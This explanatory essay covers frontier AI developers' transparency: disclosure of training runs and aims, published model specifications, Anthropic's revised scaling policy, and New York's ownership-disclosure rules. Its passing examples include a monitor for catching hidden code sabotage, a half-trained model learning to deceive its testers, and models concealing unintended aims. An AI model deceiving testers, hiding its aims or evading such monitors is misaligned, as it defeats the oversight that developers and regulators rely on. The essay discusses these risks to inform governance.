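# Transparency about the aims and people behind frontier AI, and the case for controlled development environments

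## What a frontier developer can disclose, to whom, and when

A frontier developer is one of the handful of companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an index that both companies cite, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI and Meta are the other large American developers, and SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok) and Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu compete with them. Lawmakers needed a more precise definition than "near the highest level", so they set a threshold for computing power. New York's RAISE Act, for instance, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

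Customers know frontier AI developers' products well, but it is much harder to find out what the developers are trying to build, who inside them decides, and what their models do before release. The transparency debate is about how much of this developers should disclose, and to whom. Related proposals would put the strongest models, or their development, in controlled settings that outsiders can partly observe.

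Some secrecy is clearly justified. Training a model produces a long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it, for example by training away its refusals. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning their developers don't release the weights. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight November releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, and customers can use all eight only over the internet, through the developer or a cloud company such as Amazon. Developers also guard algorithmic secrets, their unpublished methods for training better models. These are harder to protect than weights because an engineer can memorize one and leave with it.

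### A model's life, seen from outside

Before training a model, a developer plans how much computing power and what data to use, and what level of ability it hopes to reach, but outsiders see little of this plan. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, recalled that only a year earlier governments had no warning that a company was training a powerful new model, and would first hear of it from the company's blog. Data centers are harder to hide, because satellite data can show gas turbines on the site or a connection to a nearby power plant.

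Then comes training. In its first and largest phase, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. The company follows its progress with a number, the log-perplexity, on text it has kept out of the training data. For a text of N tokens, this is

L = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p(token | the tokens before it),

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Laboratories usually treat these figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI broke the habit in November 2026. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. If the logarithms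 are natural ones, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was on average about as unsure as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the recent model among 2.1.

Within two days, outsiders had used this disclosure for an analysis that nobody outside OpenAI could have done a week before. METR is an outside evaluator, a body independent of the developers that tests their models or inspects their practices. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's points and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

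Developers often use a new model internally, to write code and run experiments, before they release it. Until recently, outsiders had mostly anecdotes about this use. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam relied on data that OpenAI and Google have now published about their own use, and complained that Anthropic had released less detail. He argues that the models manage much shorter tasks in real research than well-known forecasts imply. Whether or not he is right, he could not have made that argument without the companies' figures.

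The public first gets documents at release. A transparency report, which companies often call a system card or model card, covers one model's intended uses, restrictions, and test results. A safety framework sets out the developer's standing rules for finding and limiting severe risks from all its models. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), New York will require the largest developers to publish both, and to send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Some developers also publish a model specification, which states how a model should behave and whose instructions it should follow. A safety case is more ambitious than any of these because the developer must argue, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

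A developer need not release a model to everyone at once. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI first showed GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess its capabilities. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards than the publicly available version, mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme. Under controlled access of this kind, vetted users run the model subject to conditions and never receive the weights.

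### From publishing to withholding

The leading laboratories used to be more open. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit that encouraged its researchers to publish and promised to share any patents with the world. In his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the code. The companies allowed this partly out of altruism and partly because it helped them hire able young researchers, who wanted to build reputations.

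In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but held back the largest version because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive text in bulk. It released bigger versions over the following months and the full model in November. Many researchers thought this was too cautious, but they knew what OpenAI was holding back and they got it within the year. The GPT-4 technical report of March 2023 gave many test results but left out the model's size and design, the hardware, the computing power, the make-up of the data and the training method. OpenAI again cited safety as a reason for withholding information, but this time it also cited competition.

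Bostrom had considered this path in advance, in which a project publishes freely while dangerous systems are far off and closes up later. The project would get the early benefits of openness and avoid the later drawbacks. But if a developer can reverse its openness whenever it likes, he saw, that openness is not a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, and such a promise was one of the main reasons to want openness. OpenAI's record fits this account rather well.

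### Openness is several things

A developer can be open about some things and closed about others. OpenAI said a lot about what GPT-4 could do and almost nothing about how it built the model. Bostrom's paper distinguishes openness about science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities, expectations, goals, plans and governance structure, and the case for openness may differ for each. He welcomed openness about goals, for example, but worried that openness about science and code would tighten the race between developers.

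Each of these also comes in degrees. Bostrom pointed out that even the most open laboratory of 2017 could have gone further by putting always-on webcams and microphones in its offices so that outsiders could listen to management meetings. Nobody was proposing that, but there are many options between that and complete secrecy. One is an embedded evaluator, an outsider with continuing access inside the company. Another is a semi-transparent development site, a secured place for research and training from which only some kinds of information leave.

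Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, divided the list into two broader groups, technical information (papers, data, code) and strategic information (goals, forecasts, who sits on the ethics board). Key personnel are the people who own or direct a developer, can override its decisions, or have privileged access to its strongest models, and facts about them would count as strategic information. She also showed that a developer can disclose only part of an item. It could publish the code that defines what a system optimises for and withhold the code that does the optimising, so that the public learns the system's aim but not the means of achieving it.

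All this depends on a condition that Bostrom states, which is that a developer can be open about one thing without giving away much about another. OpenAI's perplexity chart suggests that this can be difficult. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) combined the chart's labels with public remarks by OpenAI staff and inferred that two of the company's large training efforts were five or six months apart. gw also argued that the sudden improvement was probably two years of ordinary human research arriving at once. gw presents these as guesses, but OpenAI had set out to publish a measure of capability, and strangers used it to estimate the company's schedule and research history. OpenAI's competitors know much more and presumably made better estimates.

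### Choosing the audience and the moment

A developer also has to decide whom to tell and when. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme in which the audience depends on the kind of information. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would be reporting. Only governments receive the details of how a developer builds and deploys its models, including current and upcoming training runs. Governments, independent experts and other developers, but not the general public, receive information about risks, harms and safeguards. A developer receives this information only if it contributes its own.

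Belfield's paper supplies the public and the calendar. It starts from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. They promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society, and in those cases they would still tell trusted actors such as their home governments. Belfield asks what that should mean before a training run begins. Kolt and colleagues do not sort their categories by stage, so fitting the two schemes together takes some judgement, but the result looks roughly like this:

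| Stage | The public | The regulator | A rival developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Expected risk level; who will test the model, and for how long | Dates, computing power, data, site and security in full | Only what the public gets |
| Training | An outline of how the company will watch for surprises | Model design, training objectives and techniques | Dangerous capabilities, if the rival reports its own |
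| Internal use | Little in either scheme | Safety incidents and near misses | Incidents and near misses, on the same condition |
| Release | Transparency report | Full test results, safeguards, usage statistics | Test results and safeguards, on the same condition |

### One training run, three audiences

Imagine a company that plans to run 200,000 chips for ten million seconds, or about 116 days. If each chip does 10^15 useful operations a second, the run will use

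200,000 × 10^15 × 10^7 = 2 × 10^27 operations,

which is twenty times the New York threshold.

The developer tells the regulator nearly everything, partly so that the regulator can check the figures against each other. The number of chips, their speed and the training time must multiply to the total computing power used. If the company reports the same chips and the same total but only 60 days, the figures are inconsistent. Belfield extends the check to the size of the dataset and the expected capability, because scaling laws (the regular relations between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it) connect all of these quantities. The regulator also learns where the cluster is and how well the company guards it, so that government security staff can help, and it gains some assurance that nobody is hiding a project from whoever is supposed to monitor it.

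Belfield thinks the burden on the company is small, since it already holds all of this information. That seems right about the paperwork, but the larger burden is that the agency now holds the company's secrets too. Kolt and colleagues therefore want the receiving agency to be able to protect the information, understand it and act on it impartially. They admit that governments will need time to build that capacity.

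The company tells the public that a large training run is coming, what level of risk it expects, and that its security meets its commitments, but leaves out details that would help an attacker. It also says which outside bodies will test the model and how many weeks they will have. This adds little burden, because companies tend to name their testers in the system card anyway. Saying it early makes it a promise, so anyone can notice if the company announces eight weeks of testing and gives the testers two.

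A company can apparently predict a model's loss much better than it can predict what the model will be able to do. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but says he does not know what they will be. An honest forecast before training would therefore have to be vague about capabilities, the part people most want to know about.

Deciding whether to publish dates is hard because schools and job centres could use them to prepare for a new model, but competitors could use them to rearrange their own releases to beat it. Belfield says only that someone must weigh the benefit against the risk. The multiplication above makes this harder. A journalist who has the dates and can estimate the number of chips from the site's power supply can work out the computing power to within a modest factor, even if the company meant to keep it secret.

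A rival developer can read anything disclosed to the public. If it also reports its own findings, it learns more during the training run, for example that the half-trained model has become good at deceiving its testers, and which safeguards failed. It does not get the design or the training methods. Deciding what to withhold will be hard in practice. Kolt and colleagues concede that a state-of-the-art alignment technique (a method for making a model behave as its developer intends) counts both as a safeguard, which rivals should see, and as a capability, which they should not, and they offer no rule for deciding. Sharing information with rivals also carries a legal risk. Belfield thinks that telling the public or a government about release dates and costs should not trouble competition authorities, but that telling a few competitors in private might. He therefore suggests that companies share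 only what is necessary or pass it through a third party or a government process.

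## Disclosing what a developer is trying to build

The schemes from Kolt and colleagues and from Belfield mostly cover particular models and training runs. An outsider may also want to know why the company is training these models at all.

Here, an intention is an outcome that a developer's leaders have decided to work towards. It differs from a forecast, which can turn out wrong without anyone changing their mind or breaking their word. Companies tend to blur the two. When OpenAI announced dates for automating its own research, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called them goals. The Information described Pachocki's remarks on the same livestream as a "very specific prediction".

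A developer has at least four kinds of intentions. The broadest is its mission. OpenAI's is for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, to benefit all of humanity. A developer also has research plans for what it will build next and by when. It has a view of how its models should behave, such as refusing to help with weapons, and tries to train them to behave that way. Finally, it has plans for who will use its AI and who will profit from it. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, said in 2015 that the best defence against misuse of AI was to let as many people as possible have it (quoted by Bostrom). Ten years later Altman said he wanted OpenAI to be a platform on which other people and companies would capture most of the value.

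Someone may approve of one of these and object to another. For example, they may like OpenAI's mission but be alarmed by its plan to automate AI research. A company could also train its models to be scrupulously honest while planning to keep nearly all the profit.

### The case for publishing aims

Bostrom's argument for openness about goals and governance relies on three premises. First, outsiders give more help to projects whose aims they share, so openness favours projects with widely attractive aims. Second, rivals who expect to gain from someone else's success have less reason to cut safety work to win. Third, a society can prepare for what is coming if it knows about it.

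The premise about outsiders is plausible for those who have something to give, such as engineers, who choose where to work, and investors, who choose what to fund. But the people with the most to give are not representative of the people the technology will affect. A plan to automate most office work might attract investors because it would save employers a lot of money on wages, in which case publishing the plan would help the project even if most people disliked it.

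The premise also requires developers' stated aims to differ, but their stated missions barely do. Bostrom says in a footnote that most groups will probably regard themselves as exceptionally altruistic and safety-minded, whether or not they are. Comparing mission statements may therefore reveal little beyond how each company sees itself.

Some invented numbers help with the premise about rivals. Suppose a developer has a 50% chance of building advanced AI before its rival. By skipping safety work it could raise that to 60%, but it would add a 5% chance of a catastrophe that leaves everyone with nothing. Score winning as 1, and let s be how well the developer thinks it would do if the rival won. Its expected scores are

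with the safety work: 0.5 + 0.5s

without it: 0.95 × (0.6 + 0.4s).

If the loser gets nothing (s = 0), doing the safety work scores 0.50 and skipping it scores 0.57, so a selfish developer skips it. If the loser does nearly as well as the winner (s = 0.8), doing the work scores 0.90 and skipping it scores about 0.87, so the developer does it. The developer's choice changes when s is about 0.58.

So the premise holds only if the developer believes s is fairly high, and a sentence about benefiting humanity is unlikely to persuade it of that. Bostrom suggests stronger measures, including joint research ventures and cross-holdings of stock, in which each company owns part of the other. But a developer that thinks its rivals are reckless will still estimate s at close to zero, whatever profits they promise to share, because it expects their work to end in disaster.

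Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary safety framework, argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy also promises that if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors at the frontier can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk, it will match their overall level of caution and delay its own models until it can do so. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether this condition holds. A rival that published convincing evidence of its own caution would therefore bring the promise closer to taking effect, which is a more practical reason to publish than general goodwill.

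Disclosure meant to help society prepare has the fewest side effects. Bostrom points out that planning requires openness only about a project's plans and capabilities, so a developer can help society prepare without publishing technical details. But he also notes that a government that can see when and where a breakthrough is coming is better placed to nationalise the project, and that in one simple model he cites, developers race harder when they know each other's capabilities.

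A bigger problem is that people may know what a developer is trying to build and be unable to use that information. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it aimed to automate AI research by a target date. Seven months later, the company wrote in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that policymakers still had no reliable way to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI speeds up the development of later AI.

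### When a statement of aims is informative

The main objection to the whole argument is that statements of aim are cheap. Any company can say that it wants AI to benefit humanity, and a company that doesn't care has at least as much reason to say so as one that does. Bayes' rule makes the objection exact. Someone who hears the statement should revise their view as follows:

odds of sincerity afterwards = odds before × P(statement | sincere) / P(statement | insincere).

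If sincere and insincere developers are equally likely to make the statement, the fraction equals 1 and the listener learns nothing about whether the developer is sincere. The statement is informative only if insincere developers are less willing to make it.

Developers may be less willing to make a false statement about their aims if other people can check it. They may also hold back if the statement could hurt them, as when a company reveals its schedule to rivals or names a target that it could embarrassingly miss. Enforcement may also deter them, since courts can enforce contracts and some laws now penalize false statements.

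Imagine two developers, Alder and Birch, with identical mission statements. Alder publishes nothing more. Birch says that by June 2027 it intends to have a system that completes 60 out of 100 research tasks that would each take a skilled researcher two days. It also intends to have a monitor by then that catches 95 out of 100 acts of sabotage that an outside team hides in Birch's code. The outside team keeps both sets of tests and will publish the scores.

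Suppose observers begin with even odds that each company is sincere about safety. They think 60% of sincere developers would publish targets like Birch's, but only 20% of insincere ones would. Because Birch published its targets, the odds that it is sincere rise to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Alder stayed silent, as 40% of sincere developers and 80% of insincere ones would, so the probability that it is sincere falls to 33%.

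In June 2027 the team reports that Birch's system completed 70 research tasks and that its monitor caught 40 acts of sabotage. Birch may have been honest about its plans and found monitoring harder than it expected. But everyone can see that it is ahead on capability and far behind on safety, and they can press it on how many people and chips it assigned to each, which they cannot do effectively with Alder.

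Birch could still have gamed this by choosing targets it knew it would hit. And someone who thinks no company should automate AI research by 2027 will be more worried by Birch's sincerity than by Alder's vagueness.

### OpenAI's dated targets

OpenAI has behaved a little like Birch, at least in disclosing its capability goals. In October 2025 Altman said that the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. He added that OpenAI might totally fail, but he thought being open about the goal was in the public interest. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, when asked when artificial general intelligence would arrive, he replied that the term had become overloaded and that he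 would rather set the 2028 goal and define what it meant. This was sensible, because people can't check whether a company has achieved artificial general intelligence if they disagree about what the term means.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had its intern, which it defined as a system that works under human direction and can do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

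OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort from agents (models that carry out a task over many steps) for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Success rates, which relate more closely to the definition, had generally risen since January, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention.

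OpenAI gave more figures in a November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration*. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied greatly by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

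A few days of work is longer than any of these tasks. But the November figures count what agents did on their own, while the definition allows for human direction, so they don't refute the September claim. OpenAI's September post doesn't give a success rate below which the company would have said it had missed the target, so reasonable people could look at these numbers and disagree about whether OpenAI had built the intern on time.

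The targets were still worth publishing because they gave outsiders almost a year's notice, and OpenAI followed them with data, some of it awkward for the company. In August it restricted work on its new Astra model after finding preliminary evidence of critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2%, but researchers moved work to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI published both figures, which it would not have done if it only wanted to look cautious.

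The March 2028 goal has become less clear. In a 2026 blog post, Altman and Pachocki moved away from fully autonomous research and wrote of humans and machines working in "tandem", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. In November OpenAI added that nobody should read its reports as a sign that it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement. The aim may have changed, or only the way OpenAI describes it. A published test for what counts as an automated researcher would have made it much easier to tell.

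### Published model specifications

By October 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had both published specifications: the constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude, and OpenAI's Model Spec for ChatGPT. Anthropic also released Claude's system prompts, the instructions the model receives before each conversation begins.

Users can check this kind of disclosure more easily than most other kinds. If a specification requires a model to admit uncertainty and the model bluffs, anyone who has read the document knows that the bluffing is a fault rather than intended behavior. Because many people use the model every day, a company would struggle to mislead them for long with a thoroughly false specification.

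Customers can check only the behaviour they see, so they cannot tell whether the company also trained the model on some unpublished instruction, or whether staff use a version with different rules. Anthropic has set itself the goal of keeping central records of all its critical development work and using AI to search them for, among other things, training processes or data that are inconsistent with its public constitution. That would help most if someone outside the company could see the results.

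Even an honest specification describes only what the developer wants. Training is imprecise, and a model may pick up aims that nobody intended and conceal them. The specification also leaves open what the company will do with the model. Two developers could publish identical specifications even if one planned to sell its model to everyone and the other to keep it for itself.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

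Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that this system implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its ability to follow the safety procedures. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026.

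Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might not be able to achieve some of the stricter safeguards alone. Above all, Anthropic now thought that pausing while others continued could make the world less safe.

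The policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that crossing one would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause.

One board member described the old approach as tying the company to the mast, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The policy was less binding than that suggests. Williams and Freund found that the original version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and that the second version went further by allowing that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent ones. This exception was in a footnote, and many people took the pledge to be binding. Williams and Freund fault the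 company for not correcting them.

The pledge largely failed to meet the conditions that make a statement of aims informative. Outsiders could not check whether the moment to pause had come, and Anthropic itself was often unsure. Nobody could enforce the pledge, because the company could rewrite its own policy. Breaking it did hurt Anthropic's reputation, and Williams and Freund report that some people now have less confidence in the company's other commitments.

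In the February version, Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It also publishes safety goals for itself in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It says these are "not hard commitments" and that it will grade its own progress. Every three to six months, it will publish a Risk Report explaining why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks.

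Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. If Anthropic had kept the pledge, it could have fallen behind or used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. They prefer that it dropped the pledge openly and explained why. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting. A pause would also have been a much stronger warning than a report in which Anthropic calls the risk too high but defends going ahead.

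Their preference for honesty seems right to a point, though Anthropic had by then received credit for the pledge for more than two years. Publishing the policy at least made the reversal visible. If the policy had been an internal document, hardly anyone outside Anthropic would have known the pledge existed. Anthropic keeps old versions online, many with a marked-up comparison, and by the end of May 2026 it had listed three more revisions after the February one.

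### The Kokotajlo and Ball proposal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance and alignment researcher at OpenAI, and Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, disagreed about SB 1047, a bill to regulate frontier AI that California's governor vetoed in September 2024. The next month they set out what they agreed on in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They observed that the leading companies all said AI policy should be democratic, but that the public could hardly deliberate about systems it knew nothing about. It might pass clueless laws or fail to pass laws it needed. They proposed four measures, each of which could be a law or a voluntary commitment.

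One proposal is that developers should disclose major new capabilities during development. When a company first observes a capability that counts as major under its own safety plan, it should tell the public that the capability exists, without explaining how it was achieved. A government institute could make the announcement without naming the company.

Developers already do some of this. Anthropic's February policy gives the company 30 days to publish a discussion of an internal model once it decides that the model poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. This includes any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. OpenAI's disclosure about Astra's cyber capabilities also followed its own framework. In both cases the developer decides when it has observed enough to report, and Anthropic's trouble with blurry thresholds suggests that even a developer acting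 in good faith may find it hard to tell when it has reached that point.

Kokotajlo and Ball also wanted developers to publish their training goals in a model specification or similar document. Users could then tell intended from unintended behaviour, and researchers could collect and study the unintended cases. People would also find problems in the document sooner, much as they do in open-source code. Their most important reason was democratic, that people deserve to know what principles companies are training AI systems to follow as those systems spread through the economy and government.

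Anthropic and OpenAI were already disclosing what they were trying to build when the proposal came out, and the practice remains closer to a custom than a legal duty. In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI proposed that Congress enact requirements that build on the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The proposed requirements include safety frameworks, transparency reports and annual audits, but no duty to publish a model specification.

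The proposal's most demanding measure was for companies to publish their safety cases, with redactions where necessary. A company would have to explain how its model will pursue the intended goals, or at least why it will not cause a catastrophe. No regulator would have to approve the document. Kokotajlo and Ball wanted scientists and the public to be able to read the argument and find its mistakes.

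Anthropic's Risk Reports are the nearest equivalent, and Williams and Freund wrote in March 2026 that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. But in the same rewrite Anthropic dropped its commitment to produce an "affirmative case" for safety once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. It now recommends that the whole industry make strong arguments of this kind, but it hasn't promised to make one itself if other companies don't. The state laws mostly require a published framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, which is easier because a company can describe its procedures in full without arguing that a particular system is safe.

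Finally, Kokotajlo and Ball wanted legal protection for whistleblowers, and suggested starting from the last version of SB 1047, which covered employees who reported extreme risks or violations of the law. Lawmakers have adopted this idea more widely than the publication of training goals or safety cases. OpenAI lists protection from retaliation as part of the consensus it says has emerged from the state laws, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. Whistleblower protection matters especially for stated aims, because often only an employee can compare what a company has published with what it is trying to do.

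## Disclosing who owns, runs and can override a developer

A company keeps its stated aims only while the people in charge want it to. Anthropic's leaders had the authority to drop its pledge to pause, and they did, so anyone judging such a pledge also needs to know who could reverse it.

It makes more sense to identify key personnel by their powers than by their fame. A developer's best-known scientist may have no say over releases, while a little-known investor may appoint two directors. Grouping people by their powers gives roughly four groups.

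| Group | What the developer could disclose | What an outsider would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Large owners | Identity, votes, rights to appoint directors, stakes in suppliers or rivals | Who could replace the leadership, and who gains from a fast release |
| Directors | Who appointed each one, what they can veto, their other business interests, why they left | Whether anyone can stop the chief executive |
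| Executives who approve training and release | Who signs off each step, who can overrule them, how the company pays them | Whether a "no" from the head of safety is final |
| Staff with privileged access to the strongest internal models | How many there are, their roles, how the company vets and monitors them | How many people could steal the weights or misuse the model |

The staff in the last row can be quite junior. An engineer who can copy the weights, or run the strongest model with its safeguards off, can do a great deal of damage without anyone's approval.

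Decision rights (who can approve, veto or overrule what) are probably the most useful item in the table, but hard to describe accurately. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, alleging that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", as Harrison Dupré (2026) recalls in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Within days most of the staff had threatened to leave, Altman was back, and most of the directors who removed him had lost their seats. Even an accurate chart of OpenAI's formal powers would have misled outsiders about who would win.

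Departures are much easier to disclose. One resignation means little, since people leave for money or out of boredom. But if all three people who review releases leave in the same spring, a regulator has good reason to call them.

### Section 1428 of New York's RAISE Act

New York will soon require a small part of this disclosure. Under section 1428, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

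The statement begins with the company's name, any other names it does business under, its main address and its New York offices. A private company must then list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, which roughly means the people who actually benefit from the shares, even if a shell company holds them. It must also list anyone who owned that much in the past five years, so an investor can't avoid being listed by selling just before the filing.

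If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list covers only those who own 50% or more of the developer, so most of these lists will contain one name or none. The high threshold is easier to justify because federal securities law already requires investors to report stakes above 5% in listed companies and requires those companies to publish what their directors and top executives hold.

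Finally, the developer names three people to receive the state's inquiries, but they could all be lawyers with no influence over the company. The section requires a developer to name a director or executive only if that person owns enough of the company.

The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or anything else in the statement changes materially. It also pays a share of the cost of running the system. If it files nothing or leaves false information uncorrected, the state can, after a hearing, fine it $1,000 a day. A full year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company covered. The attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first failure to send the state a document that the Act requires, which arguably includes the disclosure statement. The Paypers reports that the state has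 opened its registration portal, but that a spokesperson would not say how the state would act against companies that fail to register.

The state must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact people's details. The section doesn't specify whether anyone outside government will see the ownership lists. The full text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts safety incident reports and assessments of internal use from the state's freedom of information law. It doesn't exempt ownership lists, so a journalist could at least request them.

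At a hypothetical private developer called Cedar, the founder's and chief scientist's shares carry ten votes each, and everyone else's carry one.

| Holder | Share of equity | Share of votes | On New York's list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company that supplies Cedar's chips | 27% | 13.0% | Yes |
| Foreign state investment fund | 14% | 6.7% | Yes |
| Venture fund | 9% | 4.3% | Yes |
| Founder and chief executive | 8% | 38.5% | Yes |
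| Chief scientist | 4% | 19.2% | No |
| Staff and small investors, each below 5% | 38% | 18.3% | No |
| Charitable foundation that appoints four of the seven directors | 0% | 0% | No |
| A rival's founder, who sold a 6% stake three years ago | 0% | 0% | Yes, as a former owner |

Cedar's filing shows that its chip supplier owns over a quarter of it, that a foreign government has a stake and that a rival's founder used to have one. These facts are worth knowing, but a reader would probably conclude from them that the cloud company is in charge. In fact, the founder and the chief scientist together cast 57.7% of the votes, and the foundation chooses a majority of the board, which it could use to dismiss the founder. If Cedar went public, its New York list would be empty because nobody would own 50%.

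Mark Zuckerberg has long controlled most of Meta's votes with a small minority of its shares, and OpenAI's lawyers say that a nonprofit board still runs the company.

The Act doesn't define "beneficially own" or "interest", so the regulator might be able to count votes as well as equity. That would put Cedar's chief scientist on the list while the company was private. The regulator can decide what else the statement must contain, so it could require companies to say who appoints their directors without waiting for a new law.

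### Regulating the company instead of the model

Most AI bills choose which models to cover and then place duties on whoever built them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that lawmakers should choose which companies to cover instead. For example, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Ball is the policy analyst who wrote the transparency proposal with Kokotajlo.

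They argue partly that thresholds for computing power go out of date quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model almost certainly fell below 10^26 operations, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It is also hard to decide which operations count towards the total. A company might use one model to write training data for another, or restart a failed run from halfway through, and two states could easily count those operations differently.

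Other dangers don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal its training methods, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee responsible for preventing theft and sabotage. It might also own two models that are dangerous only together, such as a very capable agent that lacks knowledge of dangerous biology and a weaker model that has it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A drug rarely becomes riskier because of what its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so much of banking law applies to the bank itself. Frontier AI seems closer to banking, since developers keep running and changing their models after release.

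The argument about dangers outside the model is convincing, but it supports company-wide duties more than it supports a spending threshold. A law could apply to any company that has trained one very large model and then regulate everything the company does. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and call such a law a sensible intermediate step. New York's ownership rule works roughly this way, but it adds a revenue test. A spending test would cover a laboratory that raised $5 billion, spent it all on training and sold nothing. Under New York's rule, that laboratory would not have to file an ownership statement, even though outsiders would know less about it than about almost any other developer.

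A company could try to avoid a spending test by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators have long treated companies under common control as one, and that there are so few frontier developers that the trick would be obvious. They have a weaker answer to the worry that dangerous capabilities will spread to companies that spend far less than the leaders. If that happens, they say, rules for the biggest companies would still be necessary but not enough.

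### Making named managers responsible

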